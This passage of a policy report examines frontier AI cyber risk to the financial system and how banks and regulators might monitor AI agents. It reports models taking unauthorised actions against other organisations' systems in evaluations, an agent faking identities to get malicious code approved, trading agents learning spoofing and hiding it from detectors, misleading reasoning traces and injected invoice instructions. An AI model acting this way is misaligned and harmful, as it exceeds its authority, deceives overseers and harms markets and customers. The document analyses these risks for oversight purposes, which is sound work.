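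Tests can also cause harm. Models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Pinsent Masons describes an agent that created fake online identities to try to get a person to approve malicious code.

### How financial authorities responded

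*UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (Muvija M, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in April that he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos. On 15 May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury said in a joint statement that the hacking abilities of the most advanced models were already "exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at higher speed and lower cost.

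The authorities did not mention Mythos or AISI in the statement, so the evidence that the evaluation prompted the statement is its timing and its similarity to AISI's findings. They also left out AISI's uncertainty about well-defended systems.

They told firms to:

- make sure that boards understand the risk and fund the response
- find and fix software flaws faster, using automation where appropriate
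- keep track of suppliers and of the open-source software they use
- restrict access to systems and consider AI-based defences
- prepare to contain attacks and recover quickly

The statement made existing duties more urgent, but the authorities said they did not intend it to introduce new expectations, so it gave supervisors no new rules to enforce.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU financial system, reproduced AISI's test results in its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), published in July. It had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ECB asked large banks to prepare action plans by 31 October, according to the ESRB's formal *Warning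 of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026).

### How a test can give months of warning

Mythos was a closed model, meaning that Anthropic kept its weights private and could monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model. Criminals can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

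Open models have consistently trailed the best closed ones. A test of a closed model can therefore show what criminals may be able to download later, and the lag gives banks time to prepare:

time left to prepare = lag − time since the closed model appeared

Researchers estimate the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on tests of individual skills as a closed model released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than skill tests.

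AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data on models' general performance to produce a frequently cited estimate that open-weight models are four to eight months behind the leading models. Two more recent estimates come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which measured hacking ability for the research organisation Epoch AI, and Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which compared general ability on 3 December.

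| Source | Ability compared | Open models tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's trends report | General | Several | 4–8 months |
| AISI's internal tests | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

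British and American government testers found Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, well behind the leading US models on hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The estimate of four to eight months therefore still looks reasonable for hacking, although open models have caught up faster in general ability. A bank that relied on the figure for general ability could expect the danger too early.

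If the lag for Mythos is also four to eight months, an open model with similar abilities would appear between 7 August and 7 December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos was announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 May | UK authorities publish their statement | 38 |
| 7 July | ESRB publishes its warning | 91 |
| 7 August | Four months have passed | 122 |
| 31 October | Large euro area banks' action plans are due | 207 |
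| 7 December | Eight months have passed | 244 |

When the UK statement came out, banks had about 12 weeks until the earliest date. In the euro area, the deadline for action plans was 12 weeks after that date, and banks would still have to carry out the plans.

These dates are uncertain because AISI measured how far open models lagged behind closed models released up to February 2026. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat them. In a sign of progress, however, the open model Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI first saw a model of any kind finish one of its cyber ranges in April.

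The warning time could also be shorter than the lag, because attackers may not have to wait for an open release. The ESRB expects malicious actors to obtain comparable models eventually, possibly through leaks or theft. Criminals may also get past the safeguards on a closed model that is sold to the public.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos. AISI's figures suggest this was premature, because even a four-month delay gives software companies time to fix flaws, although restricting one model can only postpone the problem.

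Open models are also cheap to use. One full attempt at AISI's main range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable on the ranges, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

A developer could delay the spread of hacking skills by making an open model worse at hacking before releasing it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). That was still well above the previous model's score of 33 percent.

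The score rose by 48 percentage points and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The model's general skills probably explain much of the remaining increase. The ESRB notes that the leading models became good at finding flaws in code even though developers trained them to write good code, not to attack it.

Removing training data may still be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, which AISI says users can often reverse easily. But Moonshot has since published the weights, which outside developers can modify, as Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) explains, so someone could train the model on the removed data.

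The model's size is another obstacle. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, and at one byte each they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. That is far too much for a home computer, but a well-funded gang could rent enough machines.

The test score does not show how many months K3.1 Pro is behind Mythos at hacking. To find out, AISI would need to run K3.1 Pro through the same exercises and ranges.

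### Disruption at many firms at once

A bank usually has some time between the discovery of a software flaw and the first attacks that use it. Researchers often give the software's maker up to 90 days to prepare a fix before they publish a serious flaw. After publication, attackers used to need days or weeks to learn how to exploit it. The ESRB says the newest models can do this within hours, and can work out the flaw from the fix. A bank that spends a week testing a fix could therefore be exposed for most of that week.

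When more flaws are found, banks also have more fixes to install. Suppose a bank can test and install 40 urgent fixes a week, but AI-assisted searches lead to 60 new ones a week. After ten weeks, it has a backlog of 200, and a new fix has to wait five weeks. The bank could test less, but a faulty fix can also stop its systems. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world.

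These delays endanger the whole financial system when many banks use the same software or supplier. Most past cyber incidents in finance affected only one institution, according to the ESRB's July report. If attackers can cheaply exploit one flaw at many banks, a customer locked out of one account may be unable to use another, and the banks will compete for the same specialists to repair their systems. The ESRB considers payment and settlement systems especially vulnerable because firms cannot easily replace them.

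Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, raised the same concern in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August. He warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk (FSB, 2026). He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted by Pinsent Masons). For example, they should be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines. Supervisors can check these preparations with cyber stress tests.

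The Record reported at the time that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more fixes, but that nobody had yet seen the newly disclosed flaws widely exploited. The ESRB expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but sees the greatest danger in the next few years. Its report gives no probability of a simultaneous attack, and one cannot be estimated from AISI's tests of single networks.

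### Controls before release

According to Pinsent Masons, Bailey also wrote that many countries lack procedures for overseeing how companies build and release the most advanced models. He called on authorities to support safe and responsible release. The ESRB's July report suggests that enforcing the EU's AI Act could address some of its concerns, but it does not call for new controls before release.

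Testing before release is especially valuable for open models. If AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model that is already on sale, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer of an open model can't do this for copies people already have, even a day after release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the US government's voluntary reviews have not covered open models so far.

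Delaying open models also hurts defenders, who can run them without sending sensitive data to a supplier. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A ban on all open models would remove that benefit, but with testing, restrictions could be limited to the most dangerous ones.

### Unequal access to the best defences

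Banks can make better use of the warning if they can search their own systems for flaws with the new model before criminals get a similar one. But Anthropic and OpenAI initially gave access mainly to US institutions, according to the ESRB. They later included some EU institutions, though not in every member state. Anthropic then withdrew access to its latest models, citing US export controls. A bank could therefore learn from AISI's published results that it was in danger but lack the best tool for finding its own flaws.

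Smaller banks have a further disadvantage because many security costs do not shrink with a bank's size. A security programme that costs $2 million a year would take 0.2 percent of income at a bank earning $1 billion, but 4 percent at one earning $50 million. The ESRB warns that weaker institutions could affect the stability of the whole system. For example, after several attacks, customers might move their deposits from small banks to large ones, even if their own bank was unharmed.

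Wider access would help, but each additional user could cause a leak. Authorities could reduce this conflict by having a few trusted teams search widely used software and send fixes to every bank. Those teams would not find flaws in software a bank wrote for itself.

### Fraud warnings based on past cases

Warnings about AI-enabled fraud usually come from past cases, not from tests of new models. Investigators collect reports from victims and banks, look for common features and circulate a list of warning signs.

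In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued such an alert about deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video that can imitate real people. Banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023, so the first victims got no warning. The nine signs in the alert included:

- identity documents that do not match the customer's other details
- a suspicious webcam program during a live identity check
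- a new account that quickly makes many payments to risky recipients

A visible flaw in a fake photograph may disappear with the next image generator, but signs in how money moves will last longer because thieves still have to move it. The alert focuses on accounts and identity checks, so it is less useful when criminals trick a legitimate account user. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The employee had a right to use the company's accounts, so the sender's bank would have seen few of the alert's signs.

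AI's share of losses from internet crime is hard to measure. The FBI's internet crime centre received reports of about $21 billion in losses for 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. Complaints involving AI accounted for about $0.9 billion of the 2025 total, or roughly 4 percent. The $0.9 billion figure is probably too low, because many victims never report a fraud and others cannot tell that the voice on the phone was artificial. It also doesn't show how much the criminals would have stolen without AI.

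Banks could get earlier warnings by testing new voice and image generators against their own checks. Suppose an old voice generator passes a bank's telephone identity check in 5 of 100 attempts and a new one passes in 30. The bank could stop identifying callers by voice before criminals adopt the new generator. It cannot assume it has four to eight months to do so, because AISI cautions that its hacking results do not apply to other abilities.

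## Monitoring agents whose signals people cannot easily read

A test before release examines a model on its own, before a bank turns it into an agent by giving it instructions, customer data, tools and permission to act. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an agent's behaviour can shift through its accumulated interactions, even without an update or a new tool. A bank can detect this drift only by monitoring the agent in use.

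Banks usually validate a statistical model before using it and review it periodically afterward. In April 2026, US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance behind this practice. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), argues that bankers must now work out many questions about agents for themselves. UK firms told the Bank of England that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents spread, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026).

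### A suspicious pattern in four layers

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes continuous monitoring in four layers: automatic checks beside each model, a system that collects records from across the firm, agents that regulators run to watch the whole sector, and independent audits.

Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with spoofing, placing orders to move the price without intending to trade them. Simulated traders have discovered this trick without instruction. In one experiment they cite, a trading algorithm trained only to maximise profit learned to spoof once it could place and cancel limit orders. In another, a generative model learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making.

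Suppose an agent wants to sell 5,000 shares that trade at $20.00. It first places orders to buy 50,000 shares at slightly lower prices. Other traders mistake these for real demand and push the price up to $20.05. The agent sells its shares for an extra $250 and cancels the buy orders.

The check beside the model can examine the whole sequence. A single cancellation proves little, because honest market makers cancel most of their orders too. But the check can look for repeated cases where the agent places large buy orders, sells, and quickly cancels the buy orders, and then slow the agent down or suspend it within milliseconds. It also records each intervention in a log that nobody can alter. There is some evidence that this could work. When researchers trained the generative model against a program that detects spoofing, the model could eventually avoid detection only by behaving like an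 honest market maker.

Now suppose the firm has two agents. Agent A places and cancels the buy orders, and agent B sells. Neither agent's own check would find the full sequence, but the firm-level system could match their records. If A places large buy orders 40 times in a month, and B sells within two seconds on 36 of those occasions, the firm has good reason to investigate. If B normally sells in 5 percent of two-second intervals, chance would produce only about two matches. The agents may not be coordinating, since B could be selling whenever the price rises. The firm could suspend A for a day to see whether B's behaviour changes, which is similar to the forced-deviation test for pricing algorithms.

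If A and B belong to different firms, neither firm has both halves of the pattern. A regulator's agent could find it by collecting records from both and comparing them with public market data. In the design, the agent would log the pattern and, if it continued, flag it to human investigators. Independent auditors could then use the firms' logs to determine which version of each agent was running, which rules applied at the time, and whether anyone ignored an alert.

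Kurshan and colleagues took results from separate simulations and described where similar tools could fit in the system. They did not build or run it, although they write in the abstract that the case study "shows" the layers stopping harmful behaviour in real time. The evidence therefore supports the checks beside each model, at least in simulated markets. The other three layers are a reasonable but untested plan.

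Parts of each layer already exist. In 2020, US brokers began reporting their share orders and cancellations to a common database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Regulators can use it to look for spoofing across firms, but it doesn't record the reasoning or the foundation model behind an order. Some securities regulators are also experimenting with AI that oversees other AI, according to Shaping Tomorrow's summary of a May 2026 report by IOSCO, the regulators' international body.

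| Layer | What exists today | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks beside each model | Trading limits, logs and shutdown controls; spoofing detectors in simulated markets | Evidence that the detectors work on AI agents in live markets |
| Firm-level records | Surveillance of the firm's trades; lists of its AI systems | Records that link each action to a model version, a reasoning trace and other agents' actions |
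| Regulator-run agents | Shared order records; early experiments with AI overseers | A live supply of records from firms' agents |
| Independent audit | Periodic reviews of controls and models | Agreed standards for auditing agents, and access to suppliers' models |

### The questions US regulators asked in October 2026

The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, identifies the other two regulators as the OCC and the FDIC and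 reports the four questions in the table. The table's other two columns suggest how an examiner might judge the answers.

| Question | A convincing answer | A weak answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the bank set clear limits on the system's use? | A list of permitted actions, amounts and data, enforced by software the agent cannot change | Limits that appear only in the agent's instructions |
| How does the bank monitor and approve the system's actions? | Records of what people approved and rejected, and how long they took | Approvers who accept almost everything within seconds |
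| Can the bank audit the decision trail? | The inputs, model version, action and approval for every decision | The agent's own explanation |
| Can the bank shut the system down quickly? | The result of a timed drill | A switch that nobody has tried |

Shutdown procedures are especially important for fast systems, since an agent that sends 20 payments a second will send 6,000 in five minutes. A useful drill would measure the time from the first bad payment to the last, including the time staff need to notice the problem and decide what to do. It should also cover unfinished work, because a bank could cause a loss by stopping a trading agent after it has bought shares but before it has hedged them.

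Human approval slows agents considerably. Someone who spends a minute on each decision can review 480 in an eight-hour day, so banks can require approval for only the most consequential actions. Reed and colleagues warn that reviewers may eventually approve whatever the AI suggests without using their own judgement. A bank could check for this by occasionally inserting a request that reviewers should reject.

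Regulators were mostly gathering information and had not issued binding new rules, according to CFi.CN. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that examiners were already asking about shutdown switches during routine visits. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella group has also given them a set of AI questions for their examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

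On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the title term for AI in general. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework distinguishes approval before an action from live monitoring by someone who can intervene. It also suggests that banks test how they would detect, contain and suspend a failing system. The framework is not legally binding, but banks usually follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

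These questions mostly concern the first two layers of Kurshan and colleagues' design. If every bank gave good answers, an examiner would know that each bank can stop its own agents, but could still miss a pattern spread across several banks.

### Actions and reasoning traces

An agent's actions are the easiest signal to read. They include payments, orders, cancellations, logins and requests for data. Each has a time and usually an amount or a recipient, and a simple program can compare these details with the agent's permissions. If the program holds each action until it passes this check, the warning comes before the harm, though perhaps only by a fraction of a second.

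It is hard to infer an agent's purpose from its actions. A trader who cancels an order may be spoofing or may have changed her mind. Actions that are each permitted can also be harmful together. For example, 50 payments of $9,000 would each pass a $10,000 limit but could send $450,000 to the same thief. A monitor therefore needs to check related actions together as well as individually.

A reasoning trace can reveal a plan or a misunderstanding before the agent acts. In the Federal Reserve's herding experiment, written explanations showed that the models often valued a share using only their own signal. A monitor that detected this mistake could have held the order and requested a new valuation.

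An agent's trace may not describe what produced its decision. Reed and colleagues write that a model's explanation "has no necessary connection with the truth". A trace can also look worse than the behaviour, as with the pricing models that wrote about price wars but never started one. A supplier may give the bank only a summary of the trace. If a developer trains an agent until its traces stop setting off the monitor, the traces may look better while the behaviour stays the same.

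A bank can use an agent's reasoning traces without assuming they are true. If an agent writes that it will buy 300 shares for a client and then orders 3,000, the bank has good reason to stop the order. The bank can also test an explanation by changing the fact it mentions. For example, if an agent writes that it declined a loan because the applicant's income was too low, the bank could submit the same application with a much higher income. If the agent still declines it, the explanation was at best incomplete.

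The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

### Messages and internal activity

Agents increasingly work in groups. One agent may divide a task among several others, possibly including some from outside the firm. Their messages can show who gave an instruction, which agents received it and how an error spread. If an agent reads a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice and passes it on, the message record could help the firm find every affected agent before they all act.

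Messages are often harder to understand than reasoning traces because they depend on information stored elsewhere. For example, a reader can't interpret "Apply plan 4 to the second list" without the plan and the list. Agents may also exchange tables or codes instead of sentences, and a bank may have only its own side of a conversation with another firm's agent. A bank could require its agents to use a fixed message format that names the task, the amount and the person who authorised it. This would make unusual requests easier to find but would not help with agents that coordinate without messages, like the trading algorithms that learned to trade less aggressively after seeing each other's effect on prices.

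The least readable signal is a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing a reply. A large model produces far too many numbers for a person to inspect, and a single one usually has no obvious meaning. Researchers can train a small program to recognise patterns in them, for example by giving it the numbers behind many replies they know to be honest or deceptive. They can also use another model to translate the numbers into ordinary text.

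Translating an agent's internal activity into text could give a bank a warning that does not depend on what the agent writes. For example, the agent might describe a transfer as routine in its trace while the translation mentions avoiding an approval limit. But the translation could be wrong, and the bank has no independent reading of the internal activity to compare it with.

One way to measure the reliability of a translation of an agent's signals is to give the agent a secret instruction in a test and check whether it appears in the translation. Suppose the instruction appears in 80 of 100 runs where the agent received it and in 10 of 100 runs where it didn't. The translation would be accurate enough to help decide which cases a person should review first, but it would be a poor basis for automatically blocking payments, especially if real secret instructions were rare.

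The supplier of a closed model controls access to the model's internal activity, so a bank can usually monitor that activity itself only if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. A supplier could monitor it for its customers, but it may not know what each bank allows its agents to do.

### A check that needs no interpretation

A bank can also look for behavioural drift without understanding any of an agent's reasoning. It only has to count the agent's decisions and compare the results with an earlier period. Lenders have long done this for credit scores with the population stability index:

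PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum covers every type of decision. Suppose that an agent handling loan applications used to approve 70 percent, refer 20 percent to a person and decline 10 percent. It now approves 50 percent, refers 20 percent and declines 30 percent.

| Decision | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Contribution |
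| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |
| Refer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decline | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.099 | 0.220 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.287** |

The index is about 0.29, above the usual alert level of 0.25. Analysts often treat a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as a reason to look more closely. Increases and decreases cannot cancel out, because the two factors in each contribution always have the same sign.

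The index depends heavily on which earlier period the bank uses for comparison. Suppose the change happens over ten months, with two percentage points moving from approvals to declines each month. If the bank compares each month with the one before, the index never exceeds 0.005. If it compares each month with the version of the agent it originally tested, the index passes 0.1 in the sixth month and 0.25 in the tenth. The bank would then have about four months between the first sign of drift and the alert.

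An alert could mean that either the agent or the applicants have changed. A recession, for example, could bring in weaker applicants, and a sound agent would decline more of them. To tell which has changed, the bank could run a fixed set of old applications through the current agent. If it still approves 70 percent of them, the applicants have probably changed, while a drop to 50 percent would mean that the agent has changed.

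The index can also stay at zero while an agent makes serious mistakes. If the agent still approved 70 percent of applications but now approved the wrong people, the shares would be the same. To catch these mistakes, the bank would need to compare decisions on individual cases or wait for the loans to go bad.

Rare but grave acts are an even bigger gap. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day, and the number that exceed its authority rises from one to ten. This tenfold increase adds only

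(0.0010 − 0.0001) × ln(10) ≈ 0.002

to the index, less than 1 percent of the alert level. If each unauthorised payment were worth $1 million, the bank could lose $10 million a day without an alert. A type of action that the agent has never taken before causes a further problem, because its old share is zero and the formula has no finite value. Analysts often deal with this by merging rare categories, which could hide the action altogether.

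Under the OCC's framework, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster. For the rare events, a bank needs fixed limits and a record of every attempt to exceed them. A single blocked payment of $1 million is a near miss and may justify an investigation even if the agent's other 9,999 payments were normal.

### Too many alerts

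A bank that monitors every action could produce more alerts than its staff can read. If it has 2,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, it would get 1,000 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would occupy about 21 people full-time, and they would probably start to dismiss alerts without much thought.

The firm-level layer could reduce the work by grouping alerts with a common cause. If a faulty update produced 800 alerts, staff would have one problem to investigate instead of 800. The bank could also prioritize actions that are large or hard to reverse. However, an attacker could then stay below the threshold, as with the $9,000 payments, so the bank would still need to review a random sample of small actions.

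### Monitors with the same faults

Only another AI system can read thousands of traces and messages a minute, but an AI monitor may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. If both run on the same foundation model, a sentence that fools the agent could also fool the monitor.

Using several monitors has no benefit if they all make the same mistakes, as with traders that take their signals from one model. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions would together miss only 1 percent if their mistakes were independent, but still 10 percent if the mistakes were identical.

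Kurshan and colleagues recommend monitors from different suppliers, with different designs and degrees of autonomy. Some would be simple rules, such as one that blocks large payments to new recipients. That rule doesn't use the invoice's text, so nothing written in the invoice can trigger an exception. Using several suppliers is less certain to help, because their models may have been trained on similar data and so may share some faults.

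The regulator's layer could also create correlated behaviour, because the design lets regulators send compulsory control updates to every firm. This would be valuable if they discovered a dangerous flaw, but a mistaken update could make hundreds of firms suspend their agents at once. Testing updates at a few firms first would reduce that danger but delay protection for the others.

### Privacy and the limits of one firm's view

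Detailed monitoring collects sensitive information. A loan agent's traces may contain customers' debts and medical bills, and a trading agent's messages may reveal a strategy. Kurshan and colleagues suggest two techniques that would let regulators learn from this data without receiving all of it.

The first, secure multiparty computation, lets firms calculate a joint result while keeping their own figures private. Suppose three firms have found 12, 30 and 8 suspicious trades. Each splits its number into three random parts (12 could become 5, 9 and −2), keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each firm then adds up the parts it holds and publishes the subtotal. The subtotals add up to the correct total, 50, without any firm revealing its own number.

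The second technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether they include a particular record. It works well for trends but is poorly suited to finding a rare, serious act, because that act may be a single record, which the noise is designed to hide.

A total across firms would not reveal that one firm's agent placed buy orders just before another firm's agent sold. The firms could use secure computation to compare the timing of their trades, but that would be slower and more complicated than computing a total. Regulators could instead collect identifiable records and tightly restrict who may use them. That would make it easier to detect spoofing across firms, but a leak would do more damage.

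Unless participants share information, each can monitor only part of the system. The bank can see what its agents do, while the supplier can see the model's internal activity and knows more about its flaws. Reed and colleagues point out that nobody in the supply chain has a complete picture, partly because companies keep what they know about risks confidential. A bank knows even less about agents that belong to its customers, such as the unauthorised ones that banks have found in retail accounts.

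Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover the developers and other companies that shape an AI system, while leaving the main responsibility with the regulated firm. Such rules could require a supplier to tell all its customers when one of them finds a serious fault. If a bank's monitor blocked a bad payment and the supplier traced it to a recent update, every other bank using that model could check its own agents the same day.

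## Official scenarios and stress exercises for AI

Monitoring can show what agents are doing now, but a dangerous pattern may not appear until a crisis. In a stress exercise, officials invent a crisis and ask firms how they would respond. The Bank of England has run such exercises for years, and in 2026 it came under pressure to run them for AI.

### The Treasury Committee's demand

Parliament's Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the UK's financial authorities, accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. The committee wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

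Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, pointed to the Bank's AI surveys, its meetings with firms and an industry taskforce that had published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and described three pieces of work:

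- The Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, and would use the results in its wider stress tests.
- It was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the financial sector.
- It was working with other authorities on simulations of herding by AI traders, the subject of Project Logos.

Both sides had a reasonable case. The Bank had done more than wait, but none of its work was quite what the MPs had asked for. The first item mainly informed the Bank's own thinking. The second would test firms, but on attacks and outages rather than market shocks. The third used artificial traders instead of real firms.

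Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle" to some extent, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). She was more critical of the Treasury, which had not yet used its powers over suppliers. The Treasury has since designated the four cloud providers, and it added five more suppliers on 17 November.

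### The Financial Policy Committee's judgements in 2026

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by Les Commons.

The FPC took a similar view in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published on 1 April. It found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. One reason was that firms considered these systems too unpredictable and hard to interpret. But the FPC expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked the Bank and the FCA to study AI agents in payments and financial markets. The committee worried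 that a firm deciding whether to use an agent might ignore harm to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market moves.

By the summer, the FPC was more concerned about attackers. In the Bank of England's July *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), it judged that recent AI advances could pose material risks to financial stability through cyberattacks and outages. These risks would depend on how fast AI improved, how far its abilities spread to criminals and how quickly firms strengthened their defences. The FPC also warned that fixing many software flaws in a hurry could itself cause outages. It said nothing new about agents in payments or trading.

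A week before the FPC's November meeting, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make markets less liquid, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The FPC returned to agents in its November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (Bank of England, 2026), saying that recent incidents had shown how hard they are to control, both individually and in groups. It discussed the customers' agents that some banks had blocked, and warned that agents could speed up deposit withdrawals even when working as intended. It wanted firms to be able to trace which agent had acted, for whom and with what permission.

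In November, as in April, the FPC thought that few firms used agents for functions vital to the financial system. But it had moved from asking for research on agents to describing specific ways they could cause harm. It also said that someone would need to assess whether safeguards for the whole system were adequate, because agents that each behave as intended can still cause harm together. By then the Bank was adapting its tests to cover AI-enabled threats, but the FPC announced no exercise on AI trading agents.

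### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A scenario designer asks what would follow if corporate bond prices fell sharply on Monday morning, without saying how likely that is. A forecaster might say that prices have a 5 percent chance of falling sharply next year, and someone could check a long series of such forecasts against what happened.

The Bank's 2026 exercise covers private markets, meaning lending to and investment in companies outside public markets. The Bank designed the scenario to represent a rare, extreme "tail-risk outcome", which the FPC called severe but plausible. The exercise will not have been wrong if the downturn never happens, and it may still have exposed a weakness that matters in a different crisis.

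Scenarios also do not depend on past examples. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, notes that financial crises occur only about once in 43 years, so models trained on data have few to learn from. He adds that nobody sees how firms and authorities react to stress until it happens. Those running an exercise can at least ask them beforehand how they would react.

Without a probability, a scenario is a poor guide to how much to spend on prevention. An exercise might show that a faulty model could cost funds £10 billion. That would justify a large investment in safeguards if the annual chance were 10 percent, but a much smaller one if it were 1 in 10,000. A supervisor can still use the exercise to find problems that are cheap to fix, such as a missing phone number or an untested backup.

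### Exercises in which firms respond to each other

The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario brings together different kinds of firms, such as banks, insurers and hedge funds. The Bank's main stress test checks whether large banks have enough capital for a severe downturn. The exploratory scenario instead examines how firms' responses affect each other:

1. The Bank describes a shock, such as a sudden rise in interest rates.
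2. Each firm states what it would buy, sell, borrow or refuse to lend.
3. The Bank adds up the answers and estimates their combined effect on prices and borrowing.
4. The firms learn the combined effect and state what they would do next.

The first exercise, which ended in 2024, covered about 50 firms and the markets for UK government and corporate bonds. It showed that some funds were counting on banks to lend them more in a crisis than the banks were willing to lend. Separate tests would have missed this mismatch, because the funds would have assumed that the loans were available and the banks would not have known that the funds were relying on them.

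The Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test covers crises in which services fail. Firms have to work out how they would keep vital services running and how long repairs would take. Suppose three banks each plan to rebuild their payment systems within 24 hours with help from the same contractor, which can rebuild only one bank's systems at a time. Each plan would work on its own, but if one attack hits all three banks, the second has to wait 48 hours and the third 72.

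In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026) said authorities should now treat disruption at many firms at once as more likely and improve their tools for testing it. She also asked whether banks need systems that would let one take over another's basic functions, as in a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. By November, the Bank was working with firms to identify the minimum activities that would have to continue after a severe disruption, starting with payments and the settlement of government bond trades.

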